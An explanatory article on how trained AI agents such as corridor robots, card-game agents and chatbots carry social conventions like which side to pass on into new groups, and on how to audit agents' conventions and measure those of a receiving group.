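# AI agents that carry one group's social conventions into another group

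## Why a trained agent brings conventions with it

People who share a space or a task rely on unwritten habits, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, when to speak, and how to decline an offer. An AI agent, a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, picks up such habits from people or other agents as it learns. It keeps them when its owners move it to another country, office or team. If the people there coordinate differently, the agent can get in their way even if it is good at its task.

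In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) trained the control program of a wheeled robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to keep right, because people in North America do. They let the robot drive itself at walking pace through a busy indoor part of a campus, where about ten people a minute came within two metres of it. Over ten runs, the safety driver walking behind it never had to take over.

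Now suppose the same robot goes to work in Singapore. People in the United States, Spain and Germany prefer the right side of a walkway, while people in Singapore, Japan and India prefer the left, according to *ACME* (2026), a dataset on how robots and pedestrians move around one another. The robot steers to its right, and the person coming towards it steers to their left. Since they face opposite ways, they end up on the same side of the corridor.

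An agent's source group is the people or agents whose behaviour it learned from, and its receiving group is those it meets after the move. A convention mismatch occurs when the agent follows one convention and the receiving group follows another. In engineering, zero-shot transfer means using an agent in a new place or group without further training, so the agent keeps its old convention.

### Conventions, norms and laws

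Most later work on convention starts from the account the philosopher David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969). He began with coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and everyone's interests largely coincide. One example came from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the local telephone system cut off calls after three minutes. To resume a call, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back, though having the other person ring back would have worked almost as well.

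Both rules are equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices, or of policies for choosing, from which no participant gains by departing alone. Lewis required a coordination problem to have at least two equilibria of a stricter kind, in which anyone who departed alone would do worse and nobody wishes that anyone else had departed. A convention is then a regularity in how a population handles a recurring problem of this kind. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out a fuller version, which adds that some other regularity would have worked if people had followed it, and that all of this is common knowledge. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

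The requirement of expectations and common knowledge is hard to apply to machines. Lewis allowed that a child may conform without any reason for conforming, and he held that such a child is not a party to the convention. A robot that keeps right because of its training is in much the same position. The philosopher Tyler Burge offered a looser account that fits machines better. He held that a convention is arbitrary because of its history and the available alternatives, and he did not require anyone to know about them. In that spirit, a convention is a regular way of coordinating that people follow because others do, where another way would have worked as well or nearly as well.

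A social norm is a rule of behaviour that group members expect one another to follow and may enforce by disapproval or punishment. Following a convention serves people's own interest because they already want to coordinate, whereas a norm of cooperation often requires them to do something they would rather skip if nobody were watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) draws this contrast and reports Cristina Bicchieri's analysis that people comply with a norm when they believe that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to.

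People's reactions to a breach help distinguish conventions from norms. Verbeek (2009), in *Conventions, Norms and Law*, gives the examples of a visitor to London who is surprised to ask directions in English and find that the stranger doesn't speak it, and a deceived spouse who is angry. He adds that few conventions remain mere conventions for long, because people come to rely on them and resent anyone who breaks them. A robot that keeps to the wrong side of a corridor may therefore surprise people at first and annoy them later.

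Agents can learn norms too, including pointless ones. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) simulated groups with a "silly rule", whose violation had no material consequences except those the group imposed. The agents had to learn both to comply with rules and to enforce them. An agent trained this way could, after moving to another group, penalise people for breaking a rule that group never had.

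A law differs from both in having an authority that enacts it and, often, officials who punish offenders. The same practice can be both a law and a convention. Lewis gives the example of Americans driving on the right. The highway patrol punishes those who drive on the left, but Americans would keep right without it, and if everyone else switched to the left they would switch too, even with the patrol there. A law can also change a convention. Verbeek explains Sweden's nationwide switch from left to right in 1967 by saying that the enactment shifted everyone's expectations together. For someone moving an agent, the practical difference is that laws are available in writing, while conventions such as which side to pass on in a hospital corridor are not.

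### The passing game

A simple game shows the effect of mismatched conventions. Two walkers meet head-on, and each keeps left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass and each gets 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets −1. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right.

Suppose 90% of the receiving group keeps left. An agent that always keeps left passes smoothly nine times in ten, so its expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that always keeps right has an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An agent that tosses a coin at every encounter passes smoothly half the time, whatever the group does, so its expected payoff is 0.

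So a firmly learned foreign convention is worse than none. If a share *p* of the group keeps left and the agent keeps left with probability *q*, the expected payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). The first factor measures how consistently the group favors one side, and the second does the same for the agent. More consistency in either raises the payoff when both favor the same side, but when they favor opposite sides, the payoff is negative and a more consistent agent lowers it further. Chen and colleagues' right-handed program passed on the right in 98% of its two-agent simulation tests. Among people who keep left nine times in ten, an agent with that habit would have an expected payoff of about −0.77 in this game.

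The ranking doesn't depend on scoring a clash as −1. If a clash scores −5 instead, as a real collision might, the agent that keeps left gets 0.4, the coin-tosser −2 and the agent that keeps right −4.4. The game leaves out that people sidestep, and that an agent with no fixed habit could watch the other person before choosing. Both would reduce the losses, but neither gives the agent a reason to keep right.

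### Three ways to acquire a convention

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy, and how conventions get into it depends on the training method.

In self-play, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself or with partners that train alongside it. Suppose that the copies in the passing game start out undecided and, by chance, keep right 52% of the time. Keeping right now has an expected payoff of 0.04 and keeping left −0.04. Training therefore makes the copies keep right slightly more often, which raises the payoff for keeping right, and before long they always do it. A chance tilt the other way would have led them to keep left. Chen and colleagues saw this in an earlier version of their program that had no rule about sides. Its passing habits depended largely on the network's starting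 values and on the random cases it trained on. Two identical agents passed each other on the right, while two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. A later network, also without a rule, tended to both pass and overtake on the right, which mixes right-handed and left-handed traffic rules.

Self-play works well in games like Go but can fail when an agent has to join a group that already has its own conventions. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) explains the difference. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. In a coordination game, the agent needs to find the equilibrium its partners already use. With two possible conventions, a self-play agent learns the right one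 half the time. In one of the paper's test games, where 20 symbols are available to name three landmarks, there are at least 6,840 incompatible codes, so the agent is very unlikely to learn the right one by chance.

Behavioural cloning instead trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions, with no reward from the task. Chance plays little part in which conventions the agent learns, because it copies whatever the source group did. But the recordings don't label which actions follow a convention. A pedestrian who steps around a pillar and one who steps to the right of a stranger both appear as a change of direction. The agent copies both, even though people everywhere step around pillars and only some groups pass strangers on the right.

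Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up conventions in two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. If that text contains several ways of declining an invitation, the model comes to favour the one most common in similar contexts. Developers then ask people to rate the model's answers and adjust it towards the answers those raters prefer. Raters judge tone and directness by the standards they know, so the model picks up their conventions too. The direction of this effect can be inferred from how the training works, but its size cannot. Unlike the corridor robot, a language model is trained on many conventions. It can answer in French or in English, and training mostly fixes what it does when nothing in the conversation calls for something else.

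### Why the training score looks fine

An agent's training score is almost useless for detecting this problem. In the passing game, two copies that both keep left score 1 per encounter, and so do two copies that both keep right.

The same thing happens in real training runs. Chen and colleagues trained one program to follow left-handed rules and another to follow right-handed rules, then measured how much longer each took to reach its goal than a straight, unobstructed walk would have taken. In tests with two agents, the average delay was 0.30 seconds for the left-handed program and 0.31 for the right-handed one. Those times alone don't show which program was which, although one passed on the left and the other on the right, each in 98% of cases.

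Testing can miss an agent's conventions because the test partner comes from the same source as the training partner. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent, and Chen and colleagues built into their method the assumption that the other agent follows the same policy. A developer who clones recorded behaviour checks the clone against more recordings of the same group, so a high score means that the agent has copied the group's conventions faithfully. If the raters who assess a language model come from the same pool as the raters who shaped it, they will find its manners normal.

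Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs to see whether they coordinate, partly resolves the circularity. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated traffic, agents earned high rewards with their training partners and lower rewards with agents that had learned to drive on the other side. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes the same pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints: policies that score well together fail with partners from other training runs. It also points out that a drop in score shows that there was a convention, but not what it was.

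Some self-play agents do about as well with partners from other training runs as with their own copies. This was true of the driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which moved from Boston to Singapore in simulation. The result rules out conventions peculiar to one run, but not conventions that all the runs share and the receiving group doesn't, because the test included no members of the receiving group.

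### Equal, unequal and contested conventions

*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) describes conventions as arbitrary choices among optimal policies, which fits the choice of which side of the road to drive on. But *ConventionPlay* (2026) treats a convention as whatever two agents need to know about their joint behaviour to coordinate, and stresses that some conventions bring much higher returns than others. Lewis had already allowed for this in his meeting-place problem, where two people may not care where they meet, both may prefer the same place, or each may prefer a different one. The table gives a standard game for each case, using the passing game above and two payoff tables from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The agent's payoff comes first and its partner's second.

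| Kind of convention | Both follow one convention | Both follow the other | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value: passing side | Left: 1, 1 | Right: 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Unequal value: a risky or a safe joint plan | Hunt stag: 2, 2 | Hunt hare: 1, 1 | 0 for the stag hunter, 1 for the hare hunter |
| Favouring different parties: which restaurant to meet at | Agent's favourite: 2, 1 | Partner's favourite: 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

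When two groups' conventions are equally good, an agent should follow those of the group it joins. The only drawback is that the agent has to be retrained.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together and eat well, or each can catch a hare alone and eat badly. Whoever goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so a mismatch hurts only the hunter who took that risk. An agent from a hare-hunting group that joins stag hunters still eats but leaves its partner hungry, while an agent that learned to hunt stag goes hungry among hare hunters, who lose nothing. With these payoffs, hunting stag makes sense only if the partner is more likely than not to join in, and Lewis gives examples with higher stakes where a hunter would need to be more than 90% confident. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that self-play tends to end in hunting hare because the partner is still a poor hunter early in training,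 so going after the stag rarely succeeds. The philosopher Seumas Miller denies that hare hunting is a convention, because a hare hunter has no preference about what the other does, but Lewis counted it as one. Lewis's view is more useful for moving agents between groups, since an agent with either habit can meet a group that has the other.

Other conventions differ in which party they favour. In the restaurant game, both people would rather meet than not, but one of them gets the better evening. Conventions about how to split a gain, including bargaining norms, are of this kind. The total payoff is 3 at either restaurant, so a score that adds up everyone's reward is the same whether the convention favours the agent's side or its partner's. Sometimes a convention evens things out over time. At Verbeek's crossroads, each driver would prefer to keep going, and under a rule that gives priority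 to traffic from the right, everyone keeps going on some days and waits on others. Where the roles are fixed, as between an employer and a job applicant, the same party can do worse every time, even when the agent and the receiving group coordinate perfectly.

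## Finding the conventions an agent has learned

Before owners move an agent, they need to know which conventions it has. Its training records are an easy place to start. The robot in *NavG* (2025) learned partly by imitating a human operator, who instinctively passed people on the right, as is common in China. The robot came to prefer the right both for passing oncoming pedestrians and for overtaking. But Chen and colleagues describe the usual human pattern as passing on the right and overtaking on the left, so someone who knew only that the robot came from a keep-right country could easily have guessed the wrong side for overtaking. An agent trained in self-play has no human operator whose habits its owners could check.

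An audit needs both cross-play tests and direct probes. Cross-play shows whether training could have produced incompatible habits and how much performance drops when those habits clash. Auditors can use direct probes to find out which habit the agent has.

### Filling in the cross-play matrix

The auditor first collects several versions of the agent, usually by rerunning its training program with different random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the chance events of training. If retraining isn't possible, the auditor can instead use agents from other suppliers or simple scripted partners that each always follow one convention.

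*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different seeds can substitute for different developers. The researchers trained 22 variants of one program for the cooperative game Yokai, with eight seeds each, and kept the 11 variants whose agents played well enough with their own training partners. Agents from the same variant but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, so changing the code revealed almost nothing that changing the seed hadn't. However, all these agents were trained with a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, so ordinary self-play agents might behave differently.

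Next, the auditor pairs every version with every other version and with a copy of itself. The joint score of agents *i* and *j*, written *J*(*i*, *j*), goes in row *i* and column *j* of a table called the cross-play matrix. The diagonal holds the self-play scores. If the task has two different roles, each pair plays it again with the roles swapped, and the auditor averages the results. Each entry should also be an average over many episodes, because agents with clashing conventions can still score well in a single game by luck.

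Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin used these scores to define a convention in the first version of *ConventionPlay*, from a workshop in May 2026. Two agents share a convention if

*J*(*i*, *j*) ≥ min(*J*(*i*, *i*), *J*(*j*, *j*)) − ε

and they belong to different conventions if

*J*(*i*, *j*) ≤ min(*J*(*i*, *i*), *J*(*j*, *j*)) − δ,

where δ is larger than ε. In words, the auditor takes the lower of the two self-play scores and asks how far the pair falls short of it. A shortfall of at most ε is close enough, and one of δ or more counts as a mismatch. Using the lower score means that a strong agent's partner isn't blamed for failing to match the strong agent's own standard.

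Take four agents, A to D, with these scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9.5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 10 |

If ε is 1 and δ is 5, a pair shares a convention when it scores at least 9 and has different conventions when it scores 5 or less. A and B share one convention, C and D share another, and a mismatched pair loses 8 of the 10 points. A pair that scored 7 would fit neither description, and the auditor would have to watch how the two agents play. It makes sense to fix both margins in advance, with ε large enough to cover random variation in the scores and δ set at the smallest loss that would matter on site.

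Researchers often report only the gap between average self-play and average cross-play, but the individual entries are worth keeping because different numbers of conventions can produce the same gap. Here the averages are 10 and 4.5, so the gap is 5.5, although there are two conventions and no pair scores near 4.5. If every pair of different agents scored 4.5, the gap would be the same, but there would be four conventions.

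Sorting pairs by eye is impractical with dozens of agents. The October 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* drops the two margins and uses a clustering program to group agents whose rows in the matrix are similar, meaning they do well with the same partners and badly with the same partners. Someone still has to choose the number of groups, based on knowledge of the task or patterns in the matrix.

### What the Hanabi agents meant by a hint

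Once the matrix shows a clash, the auditor has to identify the habits behind it. An early example of how to do this comes from the card game Hanabi. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and a hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. A perfect game scores 25. In 2019, researchers trained the same program on the two-player game 50 times and took the ten best agents. All ten scored 20 or more when playing with their own copies. When paired with each other, they scored far lower, in some cases almost zero.

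The researchers then tabulated what a player did immediately after each kind of hint. In one agent's games, a hint of any colour led the partner to discard its fourth card about 40% of the time, compared with 10% of turns overall. Another agent used the hint's colour to show which card to play. Rank hints also indicated different card positions depending on the agent. These agents were about equally good at Hanabi but had learned different conventions.

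Fukushima and Puphal have since made this kind of reading more exact by measuring a "convention gap". At each play, they calculate the card's chance of failing from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then subtract the actual failure rate. The most convention-reliant of their trained agents often played a card immediately after a hint about its colour. The player doesn't know the card's rank, so 41.1% of these plays should have failed if the hints carried only their literal meaning, but only 0.8% did. For these agents, a colour hint evidently means "play this card", and plays made right after one account for about three quarters of their total gap.

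The gap also separates convention from skill better than a score does. The same agents averaged 24.16 points, while the human players in the main set of games averaged 18.52. Yet the humans had the larger gap, at 26.2 percentage points compared with 21.7 for the agents.

Forbidding a habit and measuring how much the score falls can understate a convention's importance. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked the immediate response to a colour hint, the average score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07, because the agents often played the hinted card a turn later. The drops from blocking eight situations one at a time added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. Few tasks outside card games allow such an exact literal prediction, so auditors of robots and chatbots have to stage the situation and watch what the agent does.

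### Probing one habit at a time

An obvious way to test a robot that moves among people is to count how often it passes them on each side. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, simulated three kinds of encounter, each with one pedestrian. The pedestrian walks towards the robot in the first, is caught up by the faster robot in the second, and crosses its path at a right angle in the third. The robot's start and goal stay fixed while the pedestrian's path shifts slightly from trial to trial. When the two come close, the test program compares their sideways positions and records "left" or "right". The table gives the share of "right" for three navigation programs. CADRL is Chen and colleagues' earlier program, and the other two are later designs that come from other teams or use other networks.

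| Program | Passing | Overtaking | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 95% | 38% | 60% |
| GA3C-CADRL | 97% | 64% | 6% |
| RGL | 61% | 30% | 85% |

Wang and colleagues say the first two programs consistently prefer one side. That holds for passing, but CADRL's results for overtaking and crossing are close to an even split. A robot can evidently have a strong preference in one manoeuvre and almost none in another, so the auditor should count each manoeuvre separately. The auditor should also repeat the trials with partners of different sizes and speeds, since these changed which side Chen and colleagues' early program passed on.

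Testing a physical robot for a strong habit doesn't take hundreds of trials. A robot with no preference would take the same side in 15 or more of 20 independent trials only about 4% of the time. The other walker's behaviour matters more than the number of trials. In the hallway trials of *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), robots that signalled no side left the choice to the person, and 76% to 81% of those encounters ended on the conventional side. Counting sides there would have measured the people's convention rather than the robot's. Using a partner that walks straight ahead, starting equally often a little to the left and a little to the right, avoids this problem.

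For language agents, the counterpart is a scripted dialogue in which the auditor changes one social cue at a time. Suppose the agent offers to book a taxi and the scripted user replies, "No, thank you, I don't want to trouble you." In some communities this is a polite first refusal and the speaker expects a second offer, while in others the refusal is final. The auditor counts how often the agent offers again, then changes just one cue (the user's rank, the form of address, or the language) and repeats the count. If the user became a manager and switched to Japanese in the same step, the auditor couldn't tell which change had affected the agent's behavior.

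One version of the script should contain no cue, to show the agent's default. Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor should run every version many times and in several wordings. For a voice agent, the auditor might vary the length of a pause and measure how long a silence the agent waits through before it starts talking. After testing each change alone, the auditor should test the combinations that will occur on site, since an agent may defer to managers in one language but not in another.

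### How an audit can mislead

A small number of training runs can miss rare conventions. If one run in ten learns a convention, there is a 43% chance that none of eight runs will learn it, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Some conventions are rare because they are hard to find by chance. The October version of *ConventionPlay* includes a test game with four equally rewarding conventions, which can be carried out with one, one, two and six different actions. Self-play mostly found the convention with six, and only a few agents learned the hardest to find. People in the receiving group could well be using one of those.

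Comparing more training runs won't reveal a convention that all the runs share. In the 2019 Hanabi tests, for example, a second program learned nearly the same strategy every time, mostly using rank hints to mark the newest card as playable. Pairing an agent with scripted partners that follow a different convention would expose the one it has learned.

Sriraman and colleagues warn that agent A may work well with B, and B with C, while A and C fail together. For example, if A speaks only English, C only French and B both, B can talk to both A and C, but they can't talk to each other. The ε and δ definition can't consistently assign B to a convention, because it requires an agent in one convention to do badly with everyone in another. The October version allows an adaptable agent to belong to several conventions, but the grouping programs it tests still put each agent in only one. An auditor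 who reads only the group labels could therefore mistake a bilingual agent for a monolingual one, or assume that everyone in B's group can work together. Checking the individual pairs prevents both errors.

In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots together in simulation. Each robot had a goal and a forward-facing camera, but no rule about sides. When two groups met, the robots consistently yielded to the right, even those at the back. A program trained with only one robot at a time avoided obstacles but was less orderly when passing through groups. This suggests that the habit came from practice among other robots, so a test with a lone pedestrian might not reveal it. Some programs can't be tested this way at all. Wang and colleagues had to leave a fourth program out of their counts of which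 side programs chose because it didn't support scenes with a single person.

Probes should therefore include groups as large as those the agent will meet. Cross-play can also be extended to larger groups. In the four-player Hanabi tests, one agent joined three copies of another, so a poor score couldn't come from a mismatch among its partners' conventions.

**Low skill.** The earlier example can be extended with an agent W that is simply bad at the task, scoring 3 with its own copy and 2.5 with each of A and C. With ε at 1, W needs only 2 points to count as compatible, so it appears to share a convention with both A and C. With δ at 5, it would have to score −2 or less to count as different from anyone. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) divides a pair's cross-play scores by its self-play scores instead, and this measure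 has a similar problem. Two agents that score zero in both self-play and cross-play count as perfectly similar because both have failed.

The remedy is to discard incompetent agents before comparing the rest, as Wolski and colleagues did. Even then, three of the eight agents they kept in one variant were noticeably weaker than the others. At least one of these three is in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, which is enough to lower the average even without a clash of conventions.

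Competent agents can also fail together because they meet situations they never practised. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, lighting a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can identify the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so they don't need to agree on a convention. Bob still fails with a new Alice if she lights bulbs he never saw in training.

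Gessler and colleagues found the same problem in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make and deliver soup. In one layout, agents averaged 163 points in self-play and 59 in cross-play. The researchers then retrained the agents, still only with their own copies, but started each episode from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. The averages rose to 184 in self-play and 140 in cross-play, shrinking the gap from 104 points to 44. In another layout, the gap shrank from 61 to 8. Most of the gap came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions, so the remedy is more varied practice, not teaching agents the local conventions. The results may slightly overstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because all the agents drew their starting situations from one shared pool, which could have led them to the same habits.

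## Recording the conventions of the receiving group

An auditor who has found that a robot nearly always passes on the right still doesn't know whether this will cause trouble at the new site. Someone has to find out what the people there do, by reading the local rules, asking people or watching them.

Reading the rules is the easiest way to record a group's conventions, and it works well for driving. A newcomer can learn most of other drivers' expectations from traffic laws, lane markings and signals. Walking has no such code, as *ACME* points out. A building may have a sign asking people to keep left on the stairs, but the sign only shows what the management wants. Even a law can be a poor guide to behaviour. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) lists possible reasons why child marriage persists, including that people don't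 know of the law against it and that nobody enforces it.

### Asking people what they expect

Bicchieri and colleagues distinguish beliefs that a careless survey would conflate. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people do, while a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one should do. Both differ from a person's own view of what is right.

Asking people what they expect others to do, and whether they think others disapprove of those who don't, helps tell a convention from a social norm, because the behaviour looks the same on camera. If people at the new site expect one another to keep left but don't think anybody minds when someone doesn't, a robot on the wrong side is a nuisance. If they also believe that others disapprove, the robot's owners should prepare for complaints.

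*Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia* describes a health survey in which villagers were asked to think of ten people in their village and say how many always used a latrine, and how many thought that people should because it was right. The wording would transfer easily to a corridor, where the questions would be how many of ten regular users keep left, and how many think that people ought to. The first answer matters more here, since empirical expectations may be enough to sustain a practice when everyone wants only to coordinate, as *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes.

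Surveys can cover far more people and norms than observers can. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and compared the answers with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour, so an old survey may no longer describe a group's current norms.

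People can be wrong about what they and their neighbours do, so asking them can mislead. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) points out that stated expectations measure beliefs and can't stand in for actions. Asking probably works worst for habits that people perform without noticing, such as which way they sidestep or how long they pause before speaking, so somebody has to observe those.

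### Watching people pass one another

The largest body of such observations comes from *ACME*, whose research teams worked at eight sites in five countries. They also filmed pedestrians from above at seven of the sites, for 43.5 hours in total. Software traced each pedestrian's path, and people checked and corrected the results, producing about 72,100 trajectories. The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the trajectories cover only the United States, Germany, Japan and Singapore.

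To find which side people pass on, the researchers excluded anyone whose average speed was below half a metre per second. For every pair of moving people who came within four metres of each other, they found the moment when the two were closest and measured the direction of one person relative to the other's heading. Two people who pass on the right have each other on the left, so a cluster of closest approaches on the left means that people keep right.

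They calculated personal space from the same moments of closest approach, averaging the distances in each direction instead of counting the approaches. This gave separate figures for the space ahead of a walker, behind, and to each side.

The table shows what they found about sides.

| Country | Open areas | Wide corridors | Narrow corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Strongly right | No analysis | No analysis |
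| United States | Strongly right | Right | Right |
| Singapore | Left | Left | Left, but weaker |
| Japan | Left | Left | Left, but weaker |

In all four countries, people walk on the same side as they drive. The left-hand pattern was less clear than the right-hand one, and it faded in narrow corridors (one or two pedestrians wide). The narrow corridor in the United States, at Carnegie Mellon University, kept its right-hand pattern, so a lack of room to choose sides may not explain the fading. The Asian sites were more crowded, and people in crowds tend to follow the person in front and form lanes.

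Crowding had a similar effect in *Go left or right?* (2019), in which people crossed a circle to the opposite point. Overall, 68.75% detoured to the right. In the 5-metre trials, the share fell as the space filled up, but in the 10-metre trials it barely changed. So crowding is the more likely cause of the fading, although three narrow-corridor sites are too few to confirm this. Either way, a robot that keeps right may cause less trouble in a packed Singapore passage than in an open hall nearby, so its owners need counts from both.

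The method counts people who overtake each other together with people who meet head-on. This blurs the count, because when one person overtakes another, one of them passes on the left and the other on the right. Anyone repeating the method could fix this by separating pairs who walk in the same direction from pairs who walk in opposite directions. This would also keep friends walking side by side out of the passing figures.

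To record which side people pass on, an observer should watch encounters in which both people are moving. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009) had forty volunteers walk up and down a corridor 1.75 metres wide in a Bordeaux hospital. Walkers going around a person who stood still only slightly preferred the right. The preference was significantly stronger when two people walked towards each other, because each adjusted to the other. An observer who watched people avoid only pillars and parked trolleys could therefore miss most of the convention.

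### How many passings to count

*ACME* presents passing sides in charts, without percentages, so owners who want to estimate the cost of a mismatch need a count of their own. Suppose an observer records 100 passings and 80 are on the left. The true share in the group could be somewhat higher or lower. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 such counts. For a share *p* in *n* passings, it is roughly

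*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 80 out of 100 keeping left, the standard error is 0.04 and the interval runs from about 72% to 88%, so this group's convention is to keep left. With 55 out of 100, the interval runs from about 45% to 65%. This includes an even split, so the count doesn't establish a convention.

In the passing game from the first section, an agent that always keeps left has an expected payoff of 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance that the next person keeps left. If the share of passings on the left is a fair estimate of that chance, the agent can expect between 0.44 and 0.76 per encounter in the first group. In the second group, the range is −0.10 to 0.30, so the agent might do worse than one that tosses a coin. An observer would need about 380 passings to distinguish a 55% share from an even split, and at that share always keeping left would gain the agent only 0.1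 per encounter.

Published findings can rest on small counts too. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), 20 of 32 walkers in Japan turned left before an obstacle. The paper presumes a tendency to go left and suggests a link with the country's left-hand driving. But the 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 32 is about 46% to 79%, which includes an even split. Even a clearer result would reveal little about what two people do when they meet, because an oncoming person, unlike an obstacle, also chooses a side.

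The formula also assumes that passings are independent, which is often untrue. One participant in *Go left or right?* went left in every trial. If 20 colleagues pass the observer five times each, and each always takes the same side, the 100 passings carry only as much information as 20. The interval around 80% then widens to about 62% to 98%. Lanes cause the same problem, because 30 people who follow a leader down the left side have made something closer to one choice than 30. Counting each person only once, with the counting spread over several days, gives a more reliable figure.

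### Crowding and layout can look like culture

One shortcut is to take a program that predicts how people walk in one place and measure how much worse it does in another. *ACME* includes such a test, using five prediction programs trained on ETH and UCY, two older datasets that together contain about 40 minutes of recordings and 1,400 trajectories. Each program saw 3.2 seconds of a person's path and made 20 guesses about the next 4.8 seconds, and only the best guess counted. The table averages the errors of the five programs.

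| People whose paths the programs predicted | Average error along the path | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | 0.24 m | 0.50 m |
| *ACME*, everyone | 0.34 m | 0.66 m |
| *ACME*, moving people only | 0.62 m | 1.22 m |

The newest program, MoFlow, was no better than the others at avoiding the drop in accuracy. Its average error rose from 0.21 metres on the older data to 0.31 metres on the new data, and to 0.54 metres for people who were moving.

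The prediction error depends heavily on how many people are standing still, so it is a poor measure of whether the programs learned one culture's way of walking and failed on another's. Standing people are trivial to predict, with errors close to zero, and the new recordings contain many of them while the older ones contain few. Including them makes the drop in performance look small, and removing them nearly doubles the error.

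The pedestrians also differed in other ways. Some sites were far more crowded than others, and visitors to the Japanese science museum slowed down or stopped to look at exhibits. The test also pools every site, including American and German campuses, so it can't show whether the programs did worse in Singapore than in Bonn. To show that culture affected the programs' errors, a study would need to report errors for each site and compare sites with similar crowding and similar spaces.

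A single formula won't work for crowding either, because crowding slows some groups more than others. In *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009) found that walking speed depended less on density among Indian participants than among German ones. A correction based on German walkers would therefore overstate how much a crowd slows people in India. It is safer to compare the two groups at the same density.

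Effects of layout can also be mistaken for cultural differences. In *ACME*, people left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas at the same site. Corridors with the same label also varied in width, so the researchers caution against attributing differences in side clearance to culture. In open areas, where walls mattered least, the space people kept in front of them was similar everywhere, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States.

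Even in a controlled experiment, the effect of country can be confounded with something else. In *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people in Michigan and Toulouse did the same task, building towers of blocks in a small space while a robot crossed their path. Trials lasted an average of 184 seconds in Michigan and 226 in Toulouse. But the Michigan robot weighed 24.5 kilograms and the Toulouse robot 227, so nobody can tell from these times whether the French participants behaved differently or were working around a much bigger machine. Running both robots at both sites would have separated the two explanations.

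### A country is not a group

Nationality is the easiest thing to find out about a receiving group, and it is informative for some habits. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants marked on a drawing how near a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them could each come in conversation without making them uncomfortable. Jarrett (2017), in *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*, reports that the average distance for a stranger ranged from about 80 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania.

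Sex and age made much less difference. Women preferred about 3.7 centimetres more distance from strangers than men did and 2.7 centimetres more from acquaintances, but there was no detectable difference for people they were close to. Age had no clear effect on the preferred distance from strangers. For acquaintances and people they were close to, each extra year of age added about 0.08 centimetres, or roughly 3 centimetres over four decades.

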